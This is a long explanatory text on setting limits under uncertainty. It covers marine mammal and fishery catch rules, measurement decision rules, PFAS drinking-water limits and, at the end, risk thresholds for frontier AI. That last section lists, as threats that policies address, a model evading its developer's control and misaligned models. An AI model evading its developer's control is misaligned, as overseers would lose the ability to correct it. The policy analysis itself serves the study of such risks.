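The 20th percentile was no longer enough on its own. With a carrying capacity of 1,000, a recovery factor of 1 and accurate surveys, only about 40% of simulated humpback stocks recovered from 30% to 50% of carrying capacity within a century. Very large stocks, which chance affects little, narrowly missed that deadline. With a recovery factor of 0.5 and unbiased surveys, the chance of recovery was at least 95% in most cases. The default rule therefore still worked fairly well, but the earlier result for the percentile alone had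 depended on a simplified model.

The precision of the surveys had little effect on the chance of recovery, which suggests that the formula compensates for random error as intended. Bias mattered much more. When surveys counted twice the true number of humpbacks and the recovery factor was 1, no stock recovered in time. The rule was also less reliable if imprecise surveys missed part of a decline. This can happen if researchers survey only the best habitat, where animals may remain common while they disappear elsewhere.

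Stocks also face dangers unrelated to surveys. When survival varied strongly from year to year, the rule sometimes missed the 95% target even though the stock would have met it if no animals had died in fishing nets. A lower recovery factor could correct this. But if a catastrophe had a one-in-ten chance each year of killing half the stock, recovery was almost impossible however few animals people killed. Stocks also did worse when managers controlled only one of two fisheries that killed animals, because the formula assumes that the limit applies to all human-caused deaths.

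Punt and colleagues acknowledge that they largely guessed how quickly natural deaths might increase and how much non-fatal injuries might reduce births, because data on both are scarce. Their results show plausible ways for the rule to fail, but not how often these occur in real stocks.

### The probability of overfishing

US fisheries managers use a related method for the fish people mean to catch. Scientists first estimate the overfishing limit, the catch that would result from fishing at the rate expected to give the largest sustainable yield over the long term. Managers then set the permitted catch below that estimate. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Annual catch limits and other management thresholds* describes the two numbers that determine the gap. One is P* (pronounced "P-star"), the chosen probability that the permitted catch exceeds the true overfishing limit. The other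 is σ (sigma), the uncertainty in the estimate of that limit, measured as a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the formula is:

permitted catch = estimated overfishing limit × e^(z × σ)

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share P* of the area to its left. For a P* of 0.4, z is −0.253. If the estimated overfishing limit is 1,000 tonnes and σ is 0.5, the permitted catch is 1,000 × e^(−0.253 × 0.5), or about 881 tonnes. The table shows other combinations (all invented).

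| P* | Permitted catch if σ = 0.5 | Permitted catch if σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| 0.45 | 939 tonnes | 882 tonnes |
| 0.40 | 881 tonnes | 776 tonnes |
| 0.20 | 657 tonnes | 431 tonnes |

The formula usefully separates a value judgement from a scientific one. Managers choose P* by deciding how much risk of overfishing to accept, and scientists estimate σ. But a P* close to 0.5 gives little protection even when the estimate is very uncertain. With a σ of 1.0, the true overfishing limit has about a one-in-four chance of being less than half the estimate, yet a P* of 0.45 reduces the catch by only 12%.

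Managers of marine mammals have generally been more cautious. Ralston (2011) notes that the International Whaling Commission sets catches of baleen whales close to the 40th percentile of its calculated distribution, while the US marine mammal rule uses the 20th percentile of the population estimate. The two percentiles aren't strictly comparable, because the rules apply them to different quantities and each adds its own safeguards.

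The Gulf of Mexico Fishery Management Council's *ABC Control Rule* (2011) has a variant in which P* depends on the quality of the stock assessment. Poor data can then reduce the catch twice, through a lower P* and a wider distribution. That may be sensible if σ leaves out some of the uncertainty, but then it is harder to tell how much risk the managers have decided to accept.

Much depends on whether σ is realistic. The Pacific council originally based it on how much successive assessments of the same stock had differed, a method that cannot detect errors shared by all of them. NMFS (2019) reports that the council's new values of σ were higher and grew with each year since a stock's last assessment. The gaps widened most for stocks that were poorly understood or rarely assessed, and the agency expected lower catch limits for a number of stocks in 2021 and 2022. The earlier limits had been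 too high for the stated level of risk because scientists had underestimated their uncertainty, so limits could fall even if the fish had not become scarcer.

### Good surveys, old surveys and missing ones

Reducing the CV of the invented dolphin survey from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the limit from 67 to 85 without any change in the estimated population, so fishing companies have a reason to support better surveys. Their incentive is weaker than a chemical manufacturer's, because government agencies carry out many of the surveys and no single fishing company gains the whole benefit.

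Because of the same feature, overconfidence raises the limit. If researchers report a CV of 0.2 when the true value is 0.8, the dolphin limit is 85 instead of 55. Nothing in the formula reveals the mistake, so someone outside the survey team needs to check the reported uncertainty as well as the count.

Even an excellent survey becomes less informative with time. Suppose the dolphin survey had a CV of 0.2, and the stock's average growth rate since then is uncertain, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points a year. The limit would fall from 85 to about 74 after ten years and 59 after twenty, almost as low as for a new survey with a CV of 0.8. Bettridge recommends this kind of adjustment from the ninth year after a survey, or from the fifth if the recovery factor is already below 1 for another reason. Before then, NMFS relies on Wade's finding that a recovery factor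 of 0.5 can be sufficient when surveys are eight years apart.

The adjustment stops when scientists can no longer reliably estimate the minimum population. The limit then becomes undetermined, which Bettridge says is not the same as zero. Similarly, a stock does not become strategic just because nobody has information on how many animals people kill. The rule therefore tightens the limit when data are moderately poor but may set no limit when they are very poor. This is a serious weakness in a rule meant to be cautious, although setting the limit at zero whenever a survey is missing could restrict fisheries that do little harm.

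Where NMFS knows the number of deaths but not the size of the stock, it can reverse the formula to find how large the stock would have to be to withstand them:

minimum population needed = 2 × deaths ÷ (maximum growth rate × recovery factor)

If people kill 50 dolphins a year from a stock with a growth rate of 0.04 and a recovery factor of 0.5, the minimum population must be at least 5,000 for those deaths to stay within the limit. Scientists then judge from the available evidence whether the minimum population is likely to be above or below 5,000. If it is probably below, NMFS classifies the stock as strategic, even without a survey of its whole range.

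## Deciding whether a measurement meets the limit

The marine mammal formula builds the survey's uncertainty into the limit. Most limits are fixed numbers, so an inspector has to allow for uncertainty when comparing a measurement with them. The true value may be above the limit even when the measured value is below it.

Suppose the limit for a substance is 50 units and a laboratory measures 48 in a sample, with a standard uncertainty of 3. If the errors follow a bell curve and nobody knew anything about the sample beforehand, there is about a 25% chance that the true value is over 50. With a standard uncertainty of 1, the chance is about 2%.

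JCGM, the metrology committee that publishes the general rules on measurement uncertainty, covers this problem in a separate guide, *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment* (2012). The guide distinguishes a tolerance limit from an acceptance limit. The tolerance limit, called "the limit" in earlier sections, applies to the true value. The acceptance limit is the highest measured value that an inspector will pass. The gap between them is the guard band.

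To choose an acceptance limit, the inspector needs the chance that an item complies:

chance of compliance = Φ((limit − measured value) ÷ standard uncertainty)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It reaches 95% when z is 1.645, so 95% confidence requires a gap of 1.645 × 3, or about 4.9 units. There are three common rules:

- Guarded acceptance passes an item only if the inspector is 95% confident that it complies. The acceptance limit is 50 − 4.9, or 45.1.
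- Simple acceptance passes anything that measures 50 or less.
- Guarded rejection fails an item only if the inspector is 95% confident that it is over the limit. The acceptance limit is 50 + 4.9, or 54.9.

Each rule can lead to two kinds of error. A false acceptance is passing an item whose true value is over the limit, and a false rejection is failing one whose true value is within it. The table shows how often each occurs when the true value is 2 units from the limit.

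| Rule | Passes up to | Chance of passing an item truly at 52 | Chance of failing an item truly at 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | 45.1 | 1% | 84% |
| Simple acceptance | 50 | 25% | 25% |
| Guarded rejection | 54.9 | 84% | 1% |

Moving the acceptance limit makes one error rarer and the other more common. To reduce both, the laboratory has to measure more precisely. If it halved the standard uncertainty to 1.5, each error under simple acceptance would fall from 25% to 9%. The same arithmetic applies to any measurement with a known uncertainty, including an AI model's score on a test.

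### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Guarded acceptance favours the buyer or the public, because the seller loses the sale whenever the result is doubtful. ISO 14253-1, an international standard for checking the dimensions of manufactured parts, uses it by default. In the edition that JCGM describes, the guard band is two standard uncertainties, which keeps the chance that an accepted part is out of tolerance to at most 2.3%. The 2017 edition allows up to 5%, according to *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) from ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies.

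The same rule suits goods that become dangerous if they get too warm. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, gives the example of a product that must be stored at no more than 4°C. If the thermometer's 95% uncertainty were half a degree, the storage would pass only if the thermometer read 3.5°C or below.

Some product testing is less cautious. JCGM notes that electrical testing laboratories commonly control their instruments and procedures tightly, treat the remaining uncertainty as negligible, and then apply simple acceptance. This rule is also called "shared risk" because the buyer and seller each bear some of the risk of a wrong decision. But the harm may be unequal, since a false rejection costs the seller a sale while a false acceptance could injure the buyer.

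EU food inspectors use guarded rejection for mycotoxins, poisons that moulds produce in foods such as grain and nuts. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2782* (2023), they reject a consignment only if it exceeds the maximum level "beyond reasonable doubt", meaning that the result is still above the maximum after they subtract the expanded uncertainty. Expanded uncertainty is usually twice the standard uncertainty, so in the invented case they would reject only results above 56. A consignment that measured 55 would pass, although there is a 95% chance that it is over the limit.

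The regulation also allows laboratories to run a cheaper screening test first, in which uncertainty counts in the consumer's favour. Laboratories set this test so that it misses no more than 5% of samples at the maximum level, and they reanalyse any suspect sample with a more exact method. Inspectors still reject a consignment only if the final result exceeds the maximum by the full guard band, so screening will usually flag a consignment slightly over the limit, and inspectors will then usually release it.

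For pesticides, EU guidance has long set a default expanded uncertainty of 50% for enforcement decisions. If the limit is 1 milligram per kilogram, a residue has to measure more than 2 before an inspector acts, because the uncertainty is half the measured value. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/765* (2026) makes the guidance's principles for interpreting results binding from January 1, 2027, so that all member states enforce the limits in the same way.

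Guarded rejection is easy to defend when the result is a punishment. JCGM gives the example of a radar gun with a standard uncertainty of 2%. If police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. Anti-doping laboratories work similarly. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) calculates a decision limit for each drug that athletes may have in their urine only up to a threshold:

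decision limit = threshold + 1.645 × maximum permitted standard uncertainty

For the asthma drug salbutamol, the threshold is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre and the decision limit is 1,200. ILAC points out that the guard band between them is the same for every laboratory, whatever its measurement uncertainty, so an athlete has no reason to prefer a less precise laboratory.

The argument is weaker for food, because withholding a consignment protects the people who would eat it and does not require proof that anyone did wrong. A regulator could use two acceptance limits, a low one for keeping food off the market and a higher one for fining the seller. If it uses only the higher limit, consumers bear nearly all the risk from measurement uncertainty, and only a stricter maximum level could offset that.

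### The risk for one item and the average over many

The 25% chance that an item measuring 48 is over the limit assumes that the inspector knows nothing else about it. Usually the inspector has other evidence, such as the record of the factory that made it. Using that evidence requires a prior distribution, which describes how the true values vary among items before anyone measures them.

Identical readings can carry very different risks. In an invented example, the true values of items made at each of two factories have a standard deviation of 3, but the average is 40 at the first factory and 52 at the second. An item from each measures 48. For the first factory's item, the best estimate of the true value is 44, halfway between 40 and 48, and the chance that the true value is over 50 is about 0.2%. For the second factory's item, the best estimate is 50 and the chance is 50%.

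Metrologists call the risk for a single measured item the specific risk, and the average over everything a process produces the global risk. JCGM illustrates the global risk with a machine that makes electrical resistors, about 90% of which meet their specification. The manufacturer measures each one and applies a guard band of half the standard uncertainty. Of every 100 resistors, on average:

- 83 meet the specification and pass
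- 7 meet it but fail
- 9 don't meet it and fail
- 1 doesn't meet it but passes

Only about 1% of the resistors that pass are out of specification, but the manufacturer throws away 7 good ones to remove 9 bad ones. The 1% is also an average across all the resistors that pass. One that measures exactly at the acceptance limit has about a 16% chance of being out of specification, even after taking the machine's good record into account. ILAC warns that an instrument can pass a rule with a global risk of 2% and still have a specific risk close to 50%.

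A global risk is a sensible target for someone who buys thousands of resistors and can replace the bad ones. It gives less assurance to a person who depends on one item, such as a pacemaker. It also relies on a prior distribution, which often comes from the manufacturer's own records and is out of date if the process has since changed. Anyone using a global risk for safety should check those records independently.

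### Agreeing on the rule before measuring

Since 2017, ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, has required a laboratory that declares a pass or fail to use a documented decision rule. The laboratory must consider the risks of false acceptance and false rejection, and must agree on the rule with the customer unless the product specification already contains one. ILAC adds that the laboratory and customer should settle the rule before measurement begins, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with another.

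The standard doesn't prescribe a particular rule. Customers may choose simple acceptance, but UKAS insists on combining it with a cap on uncertainty. For example, a vehicle might pass if it weighs less than 2,200 kg and the expanded uncertainty is at most 100 kg. Without a cap, almost anything near the limit could pass if it were measured with a poor instrument. UKAS calls a decision that ignores uncertainty at every stage "worthless", and reports that many published test standards contain no decision rule or don't mention uncertainty. In those cases the laboratory and its customer have to add the rule.

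A rule can also have more than two outcomes. ILAC describes one that labels results just inside the limit "conditional pass" and those just outside it "conditional fail". The labels show the customer which results are doubtful, but someone still has to decide what to do with them.

EPA plans further ahead, using its data-quality-objectives process. Its *Guidance on Systematic Planning Using the Data Quality Objectives Process* (2006) has seven steps, which start with stating the problem and end with a sampling plan. In the sixth, the people responsible for the decision choose what to presume if the evidence is unclear, what error rates they will tolerate, and a "gray region" of true values so close to the limit that they will accept frequent errors there. Statisticians then work out how many samples this requires.

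In an invented example, the average concentration of a pollutant in a field must be below 50, and single soil samples have a standard deviation of 12. The team presumes that the field is contaminated until the samples show otherwise. It will tolerate a 5% chance of clearing a field whose true average is 50, and a 20% chance of failing to clear one whose average is 40. The gray region runs from 40 to 50. If the team already knows the standard deviation, the number of samples is:

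((1.645 + 0.842) × 12 ÷ 10)² ≈ 8.9, or 9 samples

The values 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to error rates of 5% and 20%, and 10 is the width of the gray region. The team clears the field if the average of the nine samples is below 43.4. Halving the gray region to run from 45 to 50 would raise the number of samples needed to 36.

The presumption can affect the result as much as the data do. If the team instead presumed the field was clean, it would order a clean-up only when the nine samples averaged more than 56.6. It would leave a field with a true average of 55 untouched about 65% of the time. Making these choices in advance is valuable mainly because nobody yet knows whom they will favour. The process makes someone state an error rate and pay for the samples needed to achieve it, though it can't show that 5% is the right rate.

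### The smallest amount a laboratory can measure

Decision rules are harder to apply when the limit is close to zero, because readings vary even when the sample is clean. In *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* (1968), the chemist Lloyd Currie applied the definitions of "detection limit" then in print to a single measurement of radioactivity and got results that differed by a factor of nearly 1,000. He proposed replacing those definitions with three separate levels.

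Suppose a laboratory measures a pollutant in water, and its readings for clean water average zero with a standard deviation of 0.4 parts per trillion (invented). If the scatter is the same for slightly polluted water, Currie's levels are:

- The critical level is 1.645 × 0.4, or about 0.7. A reading above it means that the pollutant is probably present, because clean water gives such a reading only 5% of the time.
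- The detection limit is 3.29 × 0.4, or about 1.3. This is the smallest true concentration that the laboratory will detect 95% of the time.
- The quantitation limit is 10 × 0.4, or 4. At this concentration, the standard uncertainty is 10% of the true value, which Currie considered precise enough for a useful measurement.

The critical level applies to a reading, while the detection limit applies to the true concentration. If a laboratory mistook the critical level for the detection limit, it would miss half of all samples with a true concentration of 0.7. For the same reason, "not detected" in this example means that the concentration is probably below 1.3, not that it is zero.

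Regulators often base the quantitation limit on a laboratory's demonstrated performance instead of calculating it from the scatter in measurements. For mycotoxins in food, the European Commission uses the lowest concentration at which a laboratory has shown acceptable performance on test samples. This is more realistic because it includes problems that clean samples don't reveal. However, a laboratory that never tests itself at low concentrations will have a high quantitation limit even if its equipment is excellent.

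### The US limits for PFOA and PFOS

PFOA and PFOS are long-lasting industrial chemicals in a large group called PFAS. Manufacturers used them in products such as non-stick pans and firefighting foam. In April 2024, EPA set an enforceable limit of 4 parts per trillion for each in drinking water. It also set a health goal of zero for both, because it considers them likely to cause cancer in people and knows of no safe dose.

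The US Safe Drinking Water Act requires the enforceable limit to be as close to the health goal as is feasible, taking cost into account. EPA set the limits for PFOA and PFOS at 4 parts per trillion because that is the lowest concentration that laboratories across the country can measure reliably in routine work (the "practical quantitation level"). It therefore based these limits on what laboratories can measure rather than on a tolerable level of harm and a link model. The two approaches can give very different numbers. EPA's 2022 interim health advisories, which have no legal force, were 0.004 parts per trillion for PFOA and 0.02 for PFOS, so the PFOA limit is 1,000 times its advisory level.

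A guard band is hard to use here. If a laboratory's standard uncertainty at the limit is 0.4 parts per trillion, a result would have to be below about 3.3 to be accepted, which is lower than laboratories can reliably measure. EPA instead counts any result below 4 as zero, averages a water system's results over a year, normally from four quarterly samples, and compares the average with the limit.

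This protects water companies from penalties based on unreliable readings, but it can also hide contamination. Suppose four quarterly results are 3.9, 3.9, 3.9 and 15. Their plain average is 6.7, but EPA's method counts the three low results as zero and gives 15 ÷ 4, or 3.75, so the system complies. Counting them as zero is difficult to justify statistically. A reading of 3.9 may be imprecise, but it is much better evidence of a concentration near 4 than of none, and three such readings are stronger evidence still. EPA does use low readings to decide how often systems must test. Systems may test less often if their results stay below 2 parts per trillion, and for that decision it may be enough to detect the chemical without measuring it precisely.

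The limits were still in place in late 2026. On May 18, EPA proposed keeping them but letting water systems request two more years, until 2031, to comply (EPA, *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule*, 2026). A second proposal would withdraw the limits on three other PFAS and on certain mixtures. Neither proposal was final as of November 21, according to Jones's *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (2026).

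The American Water Works Association and others are also challenging the 2024 rule in court. EPA asked the court to cancel everything except the limits on PFOA and PFOS, but in January the judges declined to do so without a full hearing. They heard arguments on September 18, mostly about EPA's procedure and whether it had enough data to justify nationwide limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits* predicts that the limits on PFOA and PFOS will survive but the others may not.

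### How decision rules go wrong

One mistake is to allow for the same uncertainty twice. ILAC notes that the limits in published standards often already include a guard band, in which case laboratories don't need to add another. Suppose engineers need the true value of a part to be below 50, and a committee writes a limit of 45 into the standard to allow for measurement error. A laboratory that doesn't know this subtracts its own guard band of 4.9 and passes only parts that measure 40.1 or less. It will fail 95% of parts with a true value of 45, even though they are 5 units below the engineers' maximum.

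Using two safety margins is not always double counting. For example, the uncertainty factors behind a permitted dose allow for differences between rats and people, while a guard band allows for laboratory error. Whoever sets a limit should state which uncertainties it already covers, because a laboratory cannot work that out from the number.

Uncorrected bias can cause the opposite problem, where items over the limit are accepted. JCGM's method assumes that laboratories have corrected for every known significant systematic error, and the guard band covers only the uncertainty they include in the calculation. Suppose a laboratory's method extracts 80% of a substance from each sample and the laboratory doesn't correct for this. An item with a true value of 55 will give readings around 44 and pass guarded acceptance about 64% of the time, even though it is over the limit of 50.

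Repeating the measurement makes this worse. The average of nine readings has a standard uncertainty of 1 instead of 3, so the guard band shrinks and the acceptance limit rises to 48.4. The average will still be close to 44, so the item will pass almost every time. Testing a sample that contains a known amount of the substance shows what share the method recovers, and dividing each reading by that share corrects the error. EU mycotoxin laboratories make this correction. In the example, it would turn a reading of 44 into 55.

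A sample can also be unrepresentative. Moulds grow in patches, so a few handfuls of grain may contain far more or far less poison than the rest of the consignment. The uncertainty that EU inspectors subtract covers only the laboratory analysis. The regulation deals with sampling error separately, for example by requiring at least 100 small samples from different places in a large consignment of grain. This makes an unrepresentative sample less likely, but the guard band doesn't allow for any sampling error that remains.

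A rule can also fail because someone chooses it after seeing the result. In the case at the start of this section, a reading of 48 passes under simple acceptance and fails under guarded acceptance, so anyone who chooses the rule afterwards can decide whether the item passes. Repeated testing has a similar effect if a single pass is enough. An item with a true value of 52 has a 25% chance of passing one test under simple acceptance, but 58% of passing at least one of three.

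Retesting is legitimate if the rule sets in advance when to do it and how to combine the results. Averaging all three readings would cut the chance of passing the item at 52 to about 12%. EU inspectors follow a rule of this kind for ergot, a fungus that forms hard, poisonous grains among cereals. They accept a consignment if the first part of the sample contains no more than half the maximum level. Otherwise they examine a second part and compare the average of the two with the maximum, so a low second result can't replace a high first one.

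## Setting a tolerable level of risk for frontier AI

A decision rule is useful only once somebody has set a limit, and for frontier AI most of the argument is still about how much harm to tolerate. Frontier models are the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use the same model to write software, summarise contracts or ask about biology, so its developer cannot foresee every use. Regulators worry most about harms that are rare and very large. A model might help terrorists make a biological weapon, help criminals disable a power grid, or escape its developer's control.

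### Three kinds of threshold

AI policy uses three kinds of threshold:

- A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In an invented example, a company might decide that releasing a model must not add more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people.
- A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop the release. An example is the ability to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus.
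- A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations, and California's law uses 10²⁶.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, assign different roles to compute, capability and risk thresholds. Developers can forecast training compute early, so a compute threshold can identify models that need closer scrutiny, but compute is a poor guide to harm. Capability is a better guide, although harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. A risk threshold addresses harm directly, but estimates of the risk from AI are still highly unreliable.

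They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable, then models how particular abilities could lead to harm. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. From then on, the company mostly tests for that ability. EPA's lead standard works similarly, because the agency reasoned from lost IQ points but inspectors measure lead in the air.

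A common measure of harm helps a company set consistent limits across different risks. Without one, it could unknowingly accept a much higher risk of death from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Choosing the tolerable level in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

However, the proposal leaves companies a lot of discretion. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company might leave a capability threshold unchanged even after finding that it allows too much risk, because the capability has large benefits or the risk estimate looks unreliable. Since every current estimate of AI risk is unreliable, a company could always use the second reason. It would help if, as they also suggest, crossing a risk threshold obliged the company to notify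 its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release.

### What the Seoul commitments and the EU code require

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The commitments let them define these thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. A company could therefore keep its promise without stating a probability. Governments at the summit said they intended to identify thresholds too.

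The EU has gone further. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code commits companies that sign it to:

1. estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk
2. define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached
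3. justify why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable
4. include a safety margin when judging whether the risk is acceptable
5. go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it is

The estimates in the first step don't have to be numbers. A company may describe a risk as "moderate", or rate its probability as "unlikely" and its impact as "high". The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to estimates of risk, so most companies can rely on capability thresholds, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

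The safety margin must allow for the possibility that the model may improve after the assessment, that the tests may fail to draw out its best performance, and that people may find ways around the safeguards. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or how to calculate it. The margin is therefore more like the "adequate margin of safety" in the US Clean Air Act than a laboratory's guard band, except that a company chooses it instead of EPA. The company must describe its margin in a report to the EU's AI Office and state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

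CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose the level of risk they consider acceptable, but must define their criteria in advance so that they cannot adjust them just before a release. This constrains each company, much like agreeing on a decision rule before taking a measurement, but it doesn't make their levels consistent with each other. Two companies could accept risks that differ by a factor of 1,000 unless the AI Office rejected their justifications.

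### California's figure of 50 deaths

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, sets numerical thresholds for severity. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

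An earlier Assembly analysis put the number of people at 100. Lowering it to 50 brought smaller disasters within the law. US regulators value a statistical life at $13 million, which makes $1 billion equivalent to about 77 deaths, so the law's two figures are similar in size.

Neither figure is a risk threshold, because risk combines the severity of harm with its probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes that definition from international safety standards. Suppose two models could each contribute to an attack that kills 60 people, and the chance of such an attack is 1 in 10 a year for the first model and 1 in 10 million a year for the second. Both exceed the figure of 50 deaths, although the first poses a million times the risk.

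The words "foreseeable and material" presumably exclude far-fetched scenarios, but they don't specify how likely a disaster must be. OSHA had the same problem with "significant risk" in the Benzene case. New York's RAISE bill had stricter wording, requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but that phrase sets no number either.

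The figure of 50 determines which risks a company's safety plan must cover. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish such a plan, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that this applies to about five to eight companies. The law doesn't set a level that the risks must stay below.

### What companies have published

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by late 2025. The researchers, mostly from the French non-profit SaferAI, gave each framework between 0% and 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which covered identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. One researcher first scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others checked the results for consistency.

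The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

No company stated its tolerance as a probability and a severity. A few gave figures for severity alone, which the table compares with California's.

| Source | Deaths or injuries | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | more than $1 billion |
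| xAI | more than 100 deaths | more than $1 billion |
| OpenAI | thousands of deaths or grave injuries | hundreds of billions of dollars |

OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires at least 100 times as much economic damage as California's law does. xAI gave figures only for misuse, such as attacks with weapons of mass destruction, and none for loss of control. Meta described in some detail the outcomes it wanted to prevent, but gave no numbers. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

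Some companies did consider likelihood. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of harms on a scale from low to very high, and NVIDIA scored risks by multiplying the two by a third factor, how easily a problem can be observed. But neither stated how much risk would be too much.

There are reasons for some caution about the percentages. The criteria come from a risk management framework that Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025, and Campos also co-wrote the scoring. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. Other evaluators might also disagree about whether a vague passage should score 25% or 50%. The finding on probabilities is firmer, because anyone can check whether a document contains one. But it covers only published frameworks, so a company with a private tolerance would have received no credit for it. Some frameworks have also changed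 since the scoring. Anthropic, for example, released a new version of its policy in February 2026.

In their framework, Campos and colleagues ask companies to state a maximum tolerable risk as both a probability and a severity, which these documents don't do. Companies would then translate that limit into pairs of measurable conditions. If a model reaches a set level of ability, its safeguards must reach a set level of effectiveness, and if they can't, the company pauses development or release. None of the 12 companies showed that its own pairs would keep the risk below a stated tolerance.

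### Why developers avoid numbers

Developers have good reasons to be wary of stating a probability. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these frameworks describe, so any estimate has to come from risk models and expert judgement. The necessary information is also split between companies, which know what their AI models can do, and governments, which have intelligence on who might want to misuse them. If a company promised to keep a risk below 1 in 100,000 a year and its estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way, the public would learn very little from comparing the two, and might even mistake a guess for a measurement.

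A numerical limit also gives staff a reason to produce low estimates. Critics of strict nuclear targets in Japan described the same danger. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts to estimate separate stages of a biological attack, which would make it harder for any one expert to sway the overall risk estimate.

Some companies argue more narrowly that the evidence on certain risks is immature. Cohere left self-replicating AI out of its framework because studies of such risks are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) because its thresholds for them were exploratory.

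The law may also discourage companies from stating numerical limits. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, as Stelling and colleagues point out, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. It is easier to show that a company has broken a promise to keep risk below 1 in 100,000 than a promise to avoid "severe" risk, so unless every company has to state a number, those that do may be more likely to be fined.

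These are strong arguments against basing a release decision on a single risk estimate alone. They are much weaker arguments against stating a tolerable level of risk, because that level is a value judgement and can be set without estimating the current risk. The NRC published its safety goals for reactors in 1986, although nobody could confirm by observation that a plant met them. A company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, and not stating it only makes it harder for others to object. The company could at least give a range, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year. The EU code lists ranges of probability and damage among the acceptable formats for a risk estimate.

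### Borrowing a level from other industries

Most regulators copy their risk thresholds from another industry or country, according to Koessler and colleagues. They cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion per year. The looser limit is Britain's for transporting dangerous substances, and the stricter one is Switzerland's for fixed installations and tunnels. A company that copied a threshold could therefore choose among limits that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

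The limits on individual risk are less varied but don't suit AI, because they are meant for hazards that threaten a limited group of people. If a frontier model exposed everyone in the world to the UK's "broadly acceptable" risk of death of 1 in a million a year, it would kill about 8,000 people a year on average. A threshold for AI has to limit total harm, as F-N curves do for industrial sites, as well as the risk to each person.

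A risk limit also has to specify which events count. US regulators licensing rocket launches used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016, they replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI company that sets separate thresholds for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks also needs to add up those risks.

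Nobody adds up the risk across companies. Suppose eight companies each held their yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years would be about 8%. Each company might consider its own share modest, but none would have chosen the combined risk.

The time period a threshold covers also matters. Twelve months would fit a company's business cycle, but making a biological weapon may take several years, so the harm could occur after that period even if the model's help was decisive.

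### Total risk or added risk

Many harms, such as cyberattacks, existed before frontier AI, so it makes sense to limit how much a model increases the risk of them, which is called marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer this approach for existing dangers, but think the increase should be measured in absolute terms rather than as a percentage. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

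The hard part is choosing what to compare the model with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack would be 1% in a world without AI, and that companies tolerate an increase of up to 0.25 percentage points. Ten models are developed one after another, and each would add 0.1 points. If each company compares its model with the world just before release, all ten pass and the chance of an attack doubles to 2%. If they all compare with a world without AI, the third model fails because it would bring the total increase to 0.3 points.

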